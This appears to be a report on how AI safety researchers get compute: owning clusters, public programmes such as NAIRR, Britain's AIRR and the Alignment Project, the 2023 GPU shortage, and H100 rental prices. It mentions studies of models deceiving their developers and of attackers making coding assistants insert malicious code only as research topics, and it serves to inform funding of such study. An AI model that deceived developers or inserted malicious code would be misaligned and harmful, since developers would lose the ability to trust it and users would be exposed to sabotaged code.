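Large owners pay less for each chip. Voltage Park paid about $20,800 per H100, while DasSarma had recently put the price of the older, slower A100 at $24,000. Both figures are rough, and prices may have changed between them, but a buyer of 24,000 GPUs has more bargaining power than a buyer of 16. The larger buyer may also get its order filled sooner when chips are scarce.

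The saving on staff is probably more important. Voltage Park had about 80 staff, or one for every 450 GPUs, and some of them must have worked in sales or management. Hofvarpnir needed at least one full-time engineer for perhaps 60 GPUs. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, that adds about 29 cents to each GPU-hour when spread over 60 GPUs running all year, compared with 4 cents over 450. A small owner can avoid the expense by having a doctoral student maintain the machines, but this takes time away from research, and the student will eventually leave.

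Some experiments are possible only on a large cluster. CZI's minimum of 96 GPUs is more than Hofvarpnir's whole Open Philanthropy grant would have bought, and Voltage Park could link more than 8,000 together. Few safety projects need that many. Most of the compute budgets that safety researchers publish would fit on one or two servers, although a study that trains several models from scratch, as one by EleutherAI and UK AISI did, can use dozens of GPUs at a time.

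Owning even a single server protects a lab from price rises and gives it control of the machine. Kravec's friends got useful work done on one gaming card. Small owners mainly lack cheap technical support and enough users to keep their machines busy.

Universities can sometimes supply both. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, is adding 424 GPUs to its cluster for a total of 1,144, according to *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026). A team of engineers supports the cluster, and the institute's rules allow people to contribute their own hardware (Kempner Institute, 2024). A safety lab at a university with a similar arrangement could buy two servers, add them to the cluster, and leave repairs to the university's engineers. The lab should first get the terms in writing, including how much priority it has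 on its own GPUs and whether it can take them if it moves.

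## The case for relying on government compute

Governments have built much bigger machines than any AI safety funder has. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. They can supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, roughly 23 times what CAIS's cluster could have supplied in 2023. Renting that much at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $95 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole main round for 2026. The British government put £225 million into the machine, according to Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer*.

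If taxpayers are going to pay for such machines anyway, private funders could spend their money on things that governments tend not to cover, such as salaries and help with applications. Most public programmes give researchers GPU time but no cash. Suppose a funder pays a specialist $150,000 a year to help safety researchers apply for public compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, the post pays for itself once the specialist has brought in 75,000 GPU-hours that the researchers wouldn't otherwise have won, which is eight awards of the standard British size.

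Some philanthropists could afford a supercomputer. Voltage Park, when a charity owned it, bought more than four times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has, and Coefficient Giving's planned spending for 2026 is about three times the cost of Isambard-AI. But few safety projects need more than a few dozen GPUs at once, so a safety funder would have little use for such a machine. A small share of a supercomputer that serves every science suits the field better. One percent of Isambard-AI is equivalent to 54 GPUs running all year.

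### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR pools time on machines at federally funded centres with contributions from companies, and has no supercomputer of its own. Its staff match research projects to whatever is available.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators. The new centre will run a single application portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers, but its duties don't include buying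 GPUs. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that sustained funding needs the approval of Congress, where members of both parties introduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law.

NAIRR, through which the American government offers compute to AI researchers across the country, was smaller at the start than it sounded. In 2024 CSET estimated that its first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that was Summit, an old supercomputer due to close in October 2024. The rest came to only about 600 H100s. The machines were also used for other work, and CSET's figures imply that the time first set aside for AI projects was worth about 1.2 million H100-hours. CAIS, a single safety nonprofit, was not far behind with its rented cluster of 256 A100s, which could have supplied the equivalent of about 850,000 H100-hours in its first 11 months, going by the chips' advertised speeds.

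NAIRR has grown since then. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-generation GPUs at federally supported centres, and about 900 A100s. Researchers want far more than this. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that they requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, although some probably asked for more than they expected to get.

Much of NAIRR is vendor credit that the government hands out. UIDP, an association for partnerships between universities and industry, put NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and companies' contributions in kind at $80 million a year. Like other vendor credits, these contributions can stop. In January 2026 the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause, while IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park were still taking projects. Voltage Park had pledged a million H100-hours, according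 to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies, which is useful for anyone planning to look for faults in those companies' models.

Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the machines are open to non-citizens. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, the May 2024 call for proposals, allowed nonprofits to apply but did not accept applications from personal email addresses.

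Early awards varied a lot in size. A protein-design lab got 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The University of Utah reported 20,000 hours for a project on compressing language models, and NYU Tandon reported 50,000 GPU-hours for one on vision models. At $2 per GPU-hour, the NYU award is worth $100,000.

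A full proposal can be up to three pages long, and about a third of it should explain how the applicant calculated the hours requested. Dahan and colleagues list requests that don't follow from the planned experiments as a common problem. NAIRR now also offers start-up awards, which give a team up to three months on one machine after a two-week review. The team can use the award to time its code and base its larger request on the result.

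### Remote access to the inside of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded project at Northeastern University, gives researchers shared access to models rather than machines. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on its GPUs. A researcher sends NDIF a short program over the internet, specifying which of a model's internal values to record or change, and gets the results back. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the project draws on NAIRR and on DeltaAI, a cluster in Illinois.

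This arrangement suits interpretability, where an experiment may be short but the model is often huge. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, so it needs two eight-H100 nodes. Renting them at $2 per GPU-hour costs $768 a day, even if the researcher runs only ten minutes of experiments. On NDIF, many researchers can take turns with one copy. But they can use only the models NDIF has loaded, and anyone training a model from scratch still has to find GPUs elsewhere.

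### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI and Zenith, a Cambridge machine built with AMD. Zenith replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge supercomputer, in October 2026. The government plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and has committed another £1 billion to this, according to its guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026).

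UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awards the time through several routes. The Gateway route is the most useful for a small safety project and gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. The same number of H100-hours would have cost about $40,000 at Lambda's October 2026 price. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the route is open to researchers in universities, companies and other British organisations, and UKRI's list of eligible bodies includes charities.

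Larger awards have come through calls with fixed deadlines. The Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. UKRI held back part of each award until the project had proved that its code worked at scale, for example by using 10,000 hours. Another call, which closed that July, offered awards of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the largest award would be worth $2.8 million, as much as CAIS spent on its whole cluster in 2023. But UKRI required academic project leads to be at least lecturers, and the call favoured AI for scientific discovery, so a young interpretability researcher had little chance of leading a project.

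Isambard-AI's first open call drew enough applications in only a few weeks to fill the machine for a year, TechInformed reported. Every call since has also been oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

### From application to first job

A postdoctoral researcher at a British university might apply through the Gateway route on 1 March to test whether an interpretability method still works on larger models. The researcher needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, and must explain what is new about the work, what it will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include resistance to adversarial attacks and systems that explain their decisions, which should make the last point easier to address for safety research.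 Links to outside websites would make the application ineligible.

A member of the AIRR team then gives the proposal a light review and puts it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI gives the available time to the top tier first, favouring people who haven't used AIRR before and choosing partly at random if there isn't enough for everyone. Any remaining time goes to the middle tier, again partly by lottery. Unsuccessful applicants have to apply again.

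If the researcher wins, UKRI sends an offer letter, asks for an equality monitoring form, and then emails a link to the project. It aims to do all this within about a month of the application, in this case by the beginning of April. According to ExCALIBUR (2024), a British programme for research software, the project lead then logs in to Isambard-AI and invites the rest of the team, preferably by university email. Each member accepts, picks a username and installs a small program that manages login certificates, after which they can submit a job.

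The first job should probably be a short test, because the ordinary processors in Isambard-AI's chips use the Arm design and the team may have to rebuild software that it compiled for a typical rented server. The three months will already have started, and UKRI doesn't allow the team to defer them. Using 10,000 GPU-hours in 90 days means keeping between four and five GPUs busy constantly. If the team spends the first three weeks fixing its code, it needs six for the rest of the period. A small cash grant for testing the code on rented GPUs before applying could therefore keep the team from wasting a good part of a much larger public award.

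A team that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask for another 5,000 if it has enough time left to use them. Teams have to copy their results elsewhere because the operators delete a project's storage after a grace period.

NAIRR's full awards take longer. Reviewers consider proposals about once a month, and a committee with members from every supplier matches the successful ones to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. The whole process can take nearly four months, so a MATS fellow who applied on the first day of a 12-week programme could finish it before running any jobs.

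### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the only programme here specifically for alignment research. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners had raised this to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 awards in early 2026, an average of about £450,000 per project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

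The compute comes largely from vendors. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits at the launch. The full amount would buy about 945,000 H100-hours, or 15,700 for each project, at $1.30 to the pound and Amazon's list price. Some projects need hardly any of this, such as one in which economists at Yale and MIT are applying theories of incentives and information to the control of AI. A Stanford team will need much more to test a more predictable way of training models on a meaningful scale. Applicants can also request dedicated hardware if their work raises security concerns, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

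The rules were fairly open to people outside universities. Companies and nonprofits in any country could apply. The lead researcher needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which excluded most doctoral students from leading a project. But AISI said it would usually pair an independent researcher with an organisation that could receive the grant.

The terms are harder on groups with little money in the bank. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit has to cover salaries and any cloud bills before AISI reimburses it. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one advance payment. Grantees can't buy equipment that they would use mainly after the project, so the grant can't fund a lab's own cluster. AISI also ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university.

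The timetable was quick for a government. First-stage applications were due on 10 September 2025 and full proposals on 15 October. AISI planned to announce its decisions by 19 November and have projects start about two weeks after signing an agreement.

The next round was less reliable for researchers planning to apply. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it said applications would reopen in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

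### University schemes in New York and Canada

Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes in New York State that share a computing centre in Buffalo. Researchers get access through the member institutions, so it is useful to a safety lab at NYU but not to a nearby independent nonprofit.

Canada's national compute platform serves more than 20,000 researchers, including over 5,800 faculty members. Its annual competition attracted 702 projects in 2025, 32 more than the year before, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025). The platform is open to every field, so safety projects compete with projects in physics and medicine. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has also supported alignment research more directly, as a founding partner of the Alignment Project.

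| Programme | Who can lead a project | Award | Planned wait | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research award | Researchers at eligible US organisations, including nonprofits | 5,000 to 50,000 hours in early examples; now up to 12 months | Up to three months, plus one to three weeks for setup | Open |
| NAIRR start-up award | As above | One machine for up to three months | Two weeks for review | Open |
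| AIRR Gateway | Employees of British universities, companies and charities | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | About one month | Open |
| AIRR's largest 2026 call | Lecturers and above, for academic projects | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or 12 months | About five weeks from deadline to earliest start | Closed in July |
| Alignment Project | Employees of universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | £50,000 to £1 million, plus compute | About 12 weeks from first deadline to start | Closed |

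### How much public compute goes to safety research

Safety researchers have used these machines. The study by EleutherAI and UK AISI that filtered dangerous biology out of training data ran partly on Isambard-AI. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project by Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, and UK AISI on whether science fiction can make AI misaligned. UK AISI ran another project there with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. In the United States, NAIRR's first 35 projects included work on the safety and security of language models, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*.

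None of these accounts gives safety's share of the GPU-hours. University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* comes closest. It reports that almost 60 projects, including safety research, used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the first part of the machine in the early months of 2025, an average of about 1,700 each, but it doesn't divide the total by subject. NSF's two-year review of NAIRR highlights five projects, and two of them concern safety. One is NDIF, and the other tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. NSF presumably chose the five to show NAIRR's range, so they are weak evidence of safety's overall share.

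NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and award of every project, so a research assistant could probably classify the projects and add up the hours in each category in a week or two. A funder should want these figures before it decides to leave compute to the government.

### Who can't use it, and for what

The eligibility rules mostly exclude people without an employer. A researcher living on a Manifund grant can't apply to NAIRR or AIRR alone. The simplest solution is for a university or nonprofit to take on the researcher, as the Alignment Project's hosts do. Funders could pay a few organisations to do this regularly.

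British nonprofits can apply to AIRR, but they face more paperwork than universities do. Only research organisations can use the Gateway route for fundamental research, so other charities have to present their work as something more applied, such as a feasibility study, and show that they are paying part of the project's cost. For a small organisation doing a feasibility study, the free compute can make up at most 70% of the total. If UKRI valued 10,000 GPU-hours at $20,000, the charity would need about $8,600 of other eligible costs. If UKRI classed the work as experimental development, the limit would be 45% and the charity would need about $24,400. Three months of one or two researchers' salaries would probably be enough, so the requirement is inconvenient but manageable.

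Publication rules could be a bigger problem for some safety work. The NAIRR Pilot's first call required all results to be "open and publishable", and NAIRR still requires teams to make their research products openly available. Someone who finds a reliable way to get a model's help with a biological weapon may have good reasons to keep the details private. It would be better to do such work on other machines, or at least to agree with NAIRR beforehand on what must be published. Isambard-AI seems more flexible, since it can keep sensitive projects separate from others.

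Government priorities also change. NAIRR's first call made safe, secure and trustworthy AI its top priority. By May 2024, AI safety was one of five specialist areas, alongside cancer treatment and farming. By January 2026, a year after a change of president, the list of focus areas included "interpretability, security and trust" but no longer included the word "safety". The change of president doesn't explain the whole shift, because AI safety lost its top place within months of the first call, under the president who had launched the pilot, as NAIRR opened up to more fields.

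The change in wording may not have mattered much to applicants. Interpretability is still on the list, and a proposal to test a model's resistance to attacks can go under security. A study of whether models deceive their developers probably fits under trust, though that depends more on the reviewer. Safety researchers can adapt, but a funder that relied entirely on public compute would let officials decide which parts of the field could grow.

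Public awards have one clear advantage when compute rental prices rise. A Gateway award granted in October 2026 contained as many hours as one granted a year earlier, while a fixed cash grant bought fewer hours than it would have the year before. This only helps applicants who win an award, and competition presumably gets tougher as renting becomes more expensive.

### Does public compute replace private money?

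Public compute adds to safety research only if private funders don't cut their own spending in response. So far there is little sign that they have. Coefficient Giving's safety spending has grown quickly while NAIRR has been running. In 2025 it gave a compute grant to Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, whose researchers had been able to apply to NAIRR for more than a year. Evidently Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, didn't think public compute was a sufficient substitute. But the spending totals can't show what funders would have spent on GPUs if NAIRR and AIRR had never existed.

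Public compute and private cash usually work well together. AIRR provides GPU time but not salaries, so a researcher may need a grant for living costs to use an award. Much depends on the private funder's terms. Suppose a foundation gives a lab $40,000 to rent GPUs, and the lab then wins 10,000 GPU-hours from AIRR. If the foundation takes its money back, the award has only replaced private spending, and the lab has little reason to apply again. If the lab can spend the $40,000 on another researcher or more experiments, both the grant and the award add to its research.

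The Alignment Project is harder to judge because private donors paid into the public fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and may well not have spent it on outside alignment research otherwise. But Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund already supported safety research, so some of their contributions would probably have gone to other safety grants. Those donors did get the benefit of AISI's expert reviewers in return. They could get more from the reviewers' work by looking, with the applicants' permission, at the 41 proposals that AISI shortlisted but didn't fund.

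Every call for Isambard-AI has had more demand than the machine could meet, so a specialist who helps safety researchers win more time on it mostly takes that time from medicine, climate research and other fields. A safety funder may think this is worthwhile, but it adds no GPU-hours, whereas renting or buying GPUs can encourage companies to supply more.

UKRI is best placed to test whether its awards replace private money, because it allocates some Gateway time by lottery. Winners and losers in the same tier should therefore be similar. If most of the losing safety projects went ahead on privately funded GPUs within a year, the awards were largely replacing private money. If most shrank or never happened, the awards were supporting research that nobody else would have funded.

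## What the 2023 GPU shortage did to small safety labs

A cash grant buys GPU time only if someone will sell it. In 2023 many buyers who had the money couldn't get as many GPUs as they needed on the dates they needed them. Journalists covered the effect on startups at length, but the effect on small AI safety groups is harder to determine because most of them were also short of money.

### Why GPUs ran short

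OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and startups, investors and cloud companies were soon competing for GPUs to build similar products. By April 2023 the three largest clouds were short of servers, according to Slashdot's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*. That August, Pascal (2023) guessed in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* that the big buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth around $15 billion. Pascal warned that this could be far too high, but even half of it would have exceeded the $4.28 billion in revenue that Nvidia's whole data-centre business earned from February to April.

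Nvidia couldn't quickly make more H100s. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, could produce enough processors but lacked capacity for the next step, a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which mounts the processor beside its memory so that data can move quickly between them. Demand for this packaging had tripled in a year, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, expected the shortage to last until the middle of 2024. TSMC's chairman expected it to last longer, about a year and a half from September 2023, as reported by Shilov (2023) in *TSMC*.

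The memory was scarce as well. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that is very hard to make. In July 2023 SK Hynix was the only company shipping the newest kind in volume, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563* (2023). Pascal estimated that each H100 took six months from the start of production to sale, so even chips started promptly in response to the spring's demand would not have reached customers until the autumn.

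Big customers had already bought much of the existing supply. Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's server business, said the company was "building plenty" and blamed shortages at cloud providers largely on capacity they had sold in advance, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley*. Boyle had an obvious interest in saying so, but the providers' customers described the same thing. One cloud executive told Pascal that the shortage was making itself worse, because companies came to see GPUs as an advantage over their rivals and hoarded them, leaving fewer for everyone else.

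Nvidia raised prices somewhat during the 2023 shortage, but not enough to end it, and it also chose its customers. According to Pascal, it wanted to know who would end up using the GPUs, and it favoured well-known names and promising startups. Cloud providers wanted long contracts. CoreWeave had borrowed $2.3 billion to build a cluster of 45,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, and a loan like that is much safer when backed by a few three-year contracts than by hundreds of one-week rentals. Older providers had lost money when GPU rents collapsed after the cryptocurrency boom, as Latent Space's *$2 H100s* recounts, so they also pushed customers to commit for years. A small lab had no famous name and couldn't promise to rent for three years, and offering to pay a little more per hour didn't make up for either.

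### What a small buyer was offered

*The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, Deccan Herald's reprint of a New York Times story from August 2023, is the best collection of cases. George Sivulka, who ran the software startup Hebbia, used to get more GPU servers just by asking his cloud provider. By that summer, his contacts at cloud companies either ignored his requests or put him on a four-month waiting list. Startups backed by the investment firm Index Ventures waited up to nine months, and the longest waits anywhere were almost a year.

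Buying wasn't much quicker. Server manufacturers told Quartz that they had waited more than six months for H100 orders. Pascal said an eight-H100 server cost $300,000 to $380,000 and called delivery times "terrible", but added that servers with four GPUs were fairly easy to get. A lab with enough money could therefore have avoided the worst of the wait if its models fit on four H100s.

Contracts were the biggest obstacle for anyone who wanted more than a handful of GPUs. In 2023 providers were asking for commitments of three to five years at $4 or more per GPU-hour, typically with 50% to 100% paid upfront, according to Latent Space. Even in 2024, when Lambda had H100s available immediately, it required customers to reserve at least 64, according to its *Private Cloud Pricing*. With that minimum, a three-year contract at $4 per GPU-hour would cost $6.7 million. Half of that upfront would be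 $3.4 million, more than CAIS spent on its whole cluster in 2023.

Eric Jonas needed far less. He had just left a computer science post at the University of Chicago to start a drug discovery company, and wanted 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. Each session would cost $1,536 at $4 per GPU-hour, about the same as Joshua Clymer's grant. Jonas told the newspaper that there was "literally no capacity". He ended up asking friends at equipment vendors and trading firms for spare GPUs.

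His case is the clearest example that money wasn't always enough. The price of the job was trivial, but nobody wanted to set aside 64 linked GPUs for one afternoon when another customer would take them for three years. Someone who needed only a few GPUs had a better chance. Pascal's report that Microsoft and Google were effectively out of capacity referred to companies seeking hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Pascal also described customers renting a handful on demand. Most published safety experiments fit on one or two nodes, so the typical safety project had less trouble getting GPUs than the startups in the news.

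### What safety groups reported at the time

In their own accounts from 2023, safety groups mostly complain about money. When Ethan Perez asked Leopold Aschenbrenner for help, the outside projects were "majorly bottlenecked on compute/API credits", according to Manifund. One of them studied whether the reasoning a language model writes out reflects how it reaches its answer. The team inserted a mistake into the reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. It repeated this at other points in the reasoning, so each question took many runs. The tests worked, but the team couldn't afford to run them often enough to develop improvements quickly. By late October, with Aschenbrenner's money, it had found a way to make the written reasoning more faithful.

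The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also cited cost in its review of 2023, which explained the need for a cluster by calling large models "expensive and cumbersome" to run. Steven Basart told WEKA that safety work had recently become "very cost prohibitive". A heading on WEKA's page mentions "GPU scarcity", but the text under it is about the difficulty of building a cluster on campus, not a lack of GPUs to rent.

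MATS had 60 fellows in the summer of 2023, at the height of the shortage. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (Drew, Gil and colleagues, 2023) named mentors' time as the programme's main constraint, and a lack of funding also limited the number of fellows. The changes planned for the next round included screening some applicants for software engineering skill and perhaps helping fellows debug their code, but not finding them GPUs. One fellow credited a mentor with getting the team access to more models and "lots of compute budget", so compute was apparently available to people whose mentor knew where to ask.

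None of these accounts describes a safety group that had the money for GPUs but couldn't find any. Such groups may well have existed, since a lab has little reason to write about an experiment it dropped. But any claim that the 2023 shortage held back safety research has to rely mainly on evidence about other people.

The evidence about academic research in general is stronger. Jonas had already found GPUs frustratingly scarce at Chicago. *Inside the hunt for AI chips* reports that Evan Conrad, who was setting up a business to rent out GPUs in small amounts, feared that many scientific institutions would "just pause their research" without it. Conrad was promoting his business, but he and his co-founder did receive hundreds of messages, including some from graduate students and research organisations.

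Surveys of academics show how few GPUs most of them had, but not whether they could have bought more. For example, 62% of respondents in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) could use fewer than eight. Some of their problems had nothing to do with the market. In spring 2024, 41% of the academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues had a university cluster that couldn't run one job across several servers. But a rich university could still buy GPUs. In October 2023 the Kempner Institute (2023) announced that it had bought 384 H100s, which would have cost $14 million to $18 million at Pascal's prices.

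### How the work changed

Working through a company's API was the easiest way to avoid the GPU market, and much of the work on Perez's projects used GPT-4 and Claude. The shortage still affected API users, because the companies were short of GPUs too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would love people to use its products less, and the shortage delayed its plans to let customers fine-tune its models, according to Pascal. Safety researchers who wanted to train a faulty version of an OpenAI model therefore probably had to wait or use an open-weight model instead. Separately from the shortage, Bucknall and Trager (2023) warned in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that closed releases made it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research.

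Labs could also use smaller models. Startup founders recommended running small open-weight models on old chips such as Nvidia's V100, according to The Information. These chips work well enough for running a model but not for training a large one, because the V100 doesn't support bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range of values, and training runs tend to go wrong without it. Safety groups probably settled for smaller models in 2023, since they still do so when short of compute. But researchers who publish on a seven-billion-parameter model seldom explain whether they couldn't find more GPUs, couldn't afford them or didn't need them.

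Delays are easier to document for startups than for safety groups. *Nvidia Chip Shortages Leave AI Startups Scrambling for Computing Power* reports that some startups postponed product launches. Among safety groups, the clearest delay was in Perez's reasoning project, and lack of money caused it.

Researchers could also join or work with a company that had GPUs, but the company might not set any aside for safety work. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but never delivered it, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with the team's work supported his account. OpenAI had far more GPUs than any nonprofit, so the team was short of compute because the company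 prioritized other work. A small lab that relied on a company's spare machines would presumably have been an even lower priority.

### How each form of supply held up

Cash worked well for API access and reasonably well for a few GPUs, but badly for anyone who suddenly needed dozens of them linked together. A funder could have doubled Jonas's budget and still not gotten him an afternoon on 64 GPUs.

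Credits for GPU time were probably worse than cash, because the holder couldn't take them to another provider. Sivulka was a paying customer and still had to wait four months, so a researcher on credits had little hope of getting GPUs sooner. Credits worked when they came with actual GPUs. In August 2023 Deccan Herald reported that Index Ventures had arranged for Oracle to provide its youngest startups with free H100s and A100s, and that two companies were about to start using the scheme. A large safety funder could have made a similar deal for its grantees without running a cluster.

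Capacity reserved before the shortage did best. CAIS opened its cluster in February, two months before the shortage at cloud providers made the news, and it had about 200 users by November. CAIS also seems to have got a good price by signing early. In mid-2023 Oracle quoted another customer close to $4 an hour for the type of A100 that CAIS rents from it, according to Pascal. At that rate, the $2.8 million CAIS spent in 2023 would have rented about 87 GPUs for 11 months, but its tax filing lists 256. The comparison rests on one anonymous quote, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

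Reserving capacity after the shortage had started was slower and riskier. In July 2023 Gajewski and Conrad (2023) proposed that startups share a cluster of 512 H100s. A group that could afford 128 GPUs for a month could instead use all 512 for a week, on a short contract. They hoped for a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, at which Jonas's six hours would have cost $672. They expected to have the GPUs in four to six weeks, but by mid-August the wait was still about a month. The founders planned to borrow $25 million with the chips as collateral. They wouldn't name their supplier in case somebody else bought the GPUs first.

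Reserved GPUs also go to whoever the operator prefers. Two investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, kept a cluster of more than 2,500 H100s for startups they had backed. Charity-owned Voltage Park offered short leases of up to 248 H100s, but it served selected startups first and planned to admit nonprofits and research institutions only from January 2024, according to *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*.

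The shortage didn't affect machines that a lab already owned. Jacob Steinhardt's lab, for example, didn't have to compete with startups for the GPUs in Hofvarpnir's cluster. Even less efficient GPUs were useful. Hebbia's engineers built a server from them and used it for smaller projects. But a lab that decided to buy hardware in the middle of 2023 had to wait in the same queue as every other buyer.

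Public compute helped at least one company. Docugami, a startup that analyses documents, had looked for GPUs for a year, and its founder had phoned everyone he knew in the industry, before it got them through Access, a National Science Foundation programme. The company had already won a grant from the foundation, which a new safety nonprofit might not have done.

### Scarcity, price or engineers

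The right remedy depends on which of these held back safety research. Reserving GPUs makes sense if labs couldn't find any, but if they found some and couldn't afford them, larger grants would have been simpler. More GPUs would have done little for a lab that had nobody to set up its experiments. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, gives some support to the last explanation. In its interviews from early 2024, small safety organisations most wanted to hire experienced empirical researchers, followed by machine-learning engineers. But the interviews were about hiring, so they can't show whether these organisations needed engineers more than GPUs.

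Records of individual requests could settle much of this. For each experiment that a lab dropped or postponed in 2023, a researcher would want to know when the lab asked for GPUs, what each provider replied, the best price the lab was offered, how much it could spend, and whether anyone on the team could have run the job. If every provider refused at any price, the cause was scarcity. Funders' files may also help. A grantee who ended 2023 with unspent compute money and an unfinished experiment probably couldn't find GPUs, while one who ran out of money early probably could.

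Comparing labs that owned GPUs with similar labs that rented them would also help. If renters began to use smaller models or publish later than owners after the spring of 2023, the shortage was probably the cause. Higher rental prices would have had the same effect, though, so the comparison would need to include some renters whose funders covered whatever the GPUs cost. It would also need to account for changes in research topics, since ChatGPT made many researchers want to work on large language models and also made GPUs harder to get.

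GPUs became scarce again in 2026, giving funders a second chance to collect this evidence as memories of 2023 fade. By April, even Nvidia's researchers couldn't get as many GPUs as they wanted, according to Fortune (2026). A funder could ask every grantee to record each GPU request, the reply and the price, which would take a few minutes each time.

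## How GPU rental prices moved from 2023 to 2026

GPU rental prices fell from 2023 until late 2025, so a funder that signed a long contract in that period usually overpaid. The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose by almost 40% in five months, so anyone who had signed one the previous autumn was paying less than the new market price.

The H100 is the best chip to follow because providers have rented it out for the whole period. It has at least three kinds of price: on-demand prices that providers advertise on their websites, contract prices that they negotiate privately, and prices that customers paid in completed rentals, which some indexes record. These prices can differ by a dollar or more on the same day, so a chart that switches from one kind to another may show a rise or fall that never happened.

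### The H100 price series

Most of the figures in the table come from the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. SemiAnalysis' ranges leave out the lowest 25% and highest 25% of prices. Google's 2023 price comes from IntuitionLabs, and the October 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

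| Date | On-demand, advertised | One-year contract (midpoint) | Completed rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | about $11 (Google only) | $2.65 to $3.30 ($2.98) | – |
| April to June 2024 | $3.90 | $2.20 to $2.50 ($2.35) | – |
| October to December 2024 | $2.85 to $3.15 | $1.90 to $2.10 ($2.00) | – |
| April to June 2025 | $2.50 to $3.00 | $1.80 to $2.10 ($1.95) | – |
| October 2025 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.45 to $1.95 ($1.70) | – |
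| January 2026 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.50 to $2.05 ($1.78) | – |
| March 2026 | sold out | $2.00 to $2.70 ($2.35) | – |
| April 2026 | sold out | $2.10 to $2.70 ($2.40) | – |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 (median) | – | $2.74 |

The price of one-year GPU rental contracts fell by 43% between late 2023 and October 2025. It then rose steeply, but by March 2026 it had only returned to its spring 2024 level.

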